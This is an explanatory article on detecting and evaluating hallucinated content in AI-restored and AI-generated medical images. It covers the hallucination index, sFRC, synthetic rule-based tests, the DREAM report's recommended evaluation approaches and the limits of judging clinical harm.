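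The index can also give a misleading ranking. Kc and colleagues compared four brain images from full MRI measurements with versions that an AI model had restored from a third of the measurements. The average index was 0.264 for the full scans and 0.230 for the restored ones, which suggests that the restored images were slightly better. But sFRC flagged 1% of the squares in the full scans and 22% in the restored ones. Four images is a very small sample, and Kc and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their explanation is convincing. The index summarises the whole image, so a small false detail barely affects it if the rest is right.

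Tivnan and colleagues suggest that the index could serve as a warning label for radiologists, but nobody has established what value should concern them. Granstedt and colleagues say that choosing a cut-off between faithful and hallucinated images "may not be trivial", and Xia and colleagues say it is unclear what value would be clinically unacceptable. Any model meant to remove all noise also gets the maximum score of 1, however accurate its images are.

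A single cut-off may not make sense anyway. Xia and colleagues point out that a false hot spot in the liver or lungs could affect a cancer diagnosis much more than one in the bowel. They suggest calculating the index for small regions and giving more weight to important organs. Someone would still have to decide which organs matter, which depends on why the doctor ordered the scan.

### Checking images of people who never existed

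sFRC can't check an image generated from noise because there is no original to compare it with. Researchers can instead train a generator on artificial images that follow rules they wrote, then test whether its output follows the same rules.

Suppose researchers draw thousands of simple pictures, each with exactly four bright discs and with the largest disc always on the left. They train a generator on these pictures and use it to make 1,000 more. Anyone can count the discs in the new pictures without medical training. If 30 of them have three or five discs, the generator breaks the four-disc rule 3% of the time.

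A rule can also be statistical. If 10% of the training pictures contain a small square, about 10% of the generated ones should too. A generator that puts a square in 25% of its pictures has learned the wrong frequency, although no single picture looks wrong. A medical image generator with the same fault could make a rare disease appear common.

Granstedt and colleagues report that researchers have found false content in how often features occur in each image, how bright they are and where they are relative to each other. They consider artificial tests useful for comparing generators on a specific task, but say that nobody knows how well the results apply to medical images.

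With real anatomy, researchers can count structures whose number they know, such as the single optic disc in each eye. Software could do this for thousands of images. But unlike invented rules, anatomy has exceptions. Most people have 12 pairs of ribs and some have an extra one, so a count of 13 could be an error or an accurate copy of a rare variant. Counting also can't show whether a faint nodule is an error, because there is no correct number of nodules for a person who doesn't exist.

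For a nodule, evaluators can only check whether the generated image matches its label. That label may be vague or hard to verify, as were the labels for white patches in Schuit and colleagues' real X-rays.

### What the DREAM report recommends

The DREAM report, a position paper by Xia and colleagues, covers PET and SPECT scans, which track a radioactive substance in the body. It defines hallucination narrowly, excluding erased lesions, and uses a reference scan to judge whether realistic content is false. Large, absurd errors, such as an extra organ, are rare in this field because the models start from a patient's own scan.

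Two of the paper's examples seem to break the rule about erased lesions. Both are SPECT images of blood flow that the paper calls "false negative", which would normally mean that an area of poor flow looks healthy. Additions and removals may be hard to distinguish in practice.

For detection and evaluation, the paper recommends combining four approaches:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
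|---|---|---|
| Compare individual images | Calculate the hallucination index, or compare measurements such as texture in important organs | Some measurements also pick up other kinds of error |
| Compare with a dataset | Check whether the model's internal description of an image resembles its descriptions of trusted images | The descriptions differ between models, so the method can't rank them |
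| Test a clinical task | Ask a doctor or a program to find or outline disease in the generated image and in the reference | Doctors are slow and programs make errors of their own |
| Train an automatic detector | Teach software using images in which experts have marked the false content | Xia and colleagues knew of no such collection for nuclear medicine |

The clinical task is the most informative about harm. Suppose a doctor outlines one lesion in the reference scan and two in the generated scan, all the same size, and one of the two exactly matches the real lesion. The Dice coefficient, a common measure of overlap, is twice the shared area divided by the total area outlined in the two scans. Here it is 2/3, and perfect agreement would be 1. The score is lower because the doctor mistook the false spot for a lesion, an error that comparing pixels can't reveal.

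Xia and colleagues also suggest that doctors rate images from 1 (severe hallucinations, unsuitable for clinical use) to 5 (none detectable), draw a box around each false finding and describe it in a few words.

Even marking the errors is difficult. For *HalluGen*, two experts marked the false regions in 50 images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This was below the paper's minimum acceptable level of 0.60. A detector trained on one expert's marks could therefore learn that expert's marking habits.

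The most practical idea in the DREAM report is to use measurements of false content to limit how far a hospital may reduce the dose. The limit would balance a known benefit, less radiation, against the risk of invented lesions, but setting it would require a cut-off that nobody has yet found.

### Why finding an error does not identify the harm

Comparing a generated image with a reference can show that a false spot exists, where it is and how large it is, but not who would be harmed. Suppose a model adds the same spot to two patients' liver images, and the software gives both errors the same score. One patient is having a scan to see whether cancer treatment is working, and the oncologist concludes that the cancer has spread and changes the drugs. The other is having a scan for kidney stones, and the doctor ignores the spot because an earlier scan shows a clear liver.

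Kc and colleagues ran into this problem. Their medical officer saw many subtle irregularities in the sharpened CT scans, but whether they mattered depended on the clinical setting. The software could locate where fat had turned into air, but the concern about how a radiologist would react came from knowledge of radiologists' work. A use specification and a list of hazard-related scenarios would record such knowledge before anyone ran the comparison.

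Some harms can occur even when the image contains no errors. For example, a developer might mistake synthetic X-rays for real cases even if the X-rays pass every anatomical count and label check.

Comparing generated images with a known truth can, however, reveal errors too convincing for radiologists to find by eye, which the planned session with teaching images lacked. A team testing a model that removes noise from patients' scans can find such errors by comparing the model's output with the reference images.

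The team could then give a radiologist the restored scans without the references and ask for a report and a recommended next step, as in ordinary work. Afterwards, the researcher would show the radiologist the reference images and ask what would have happened to each patient. The answers would cover only the diseases in the original scans, so the team would need to include patients with small or unusual lesions that the model might erase.
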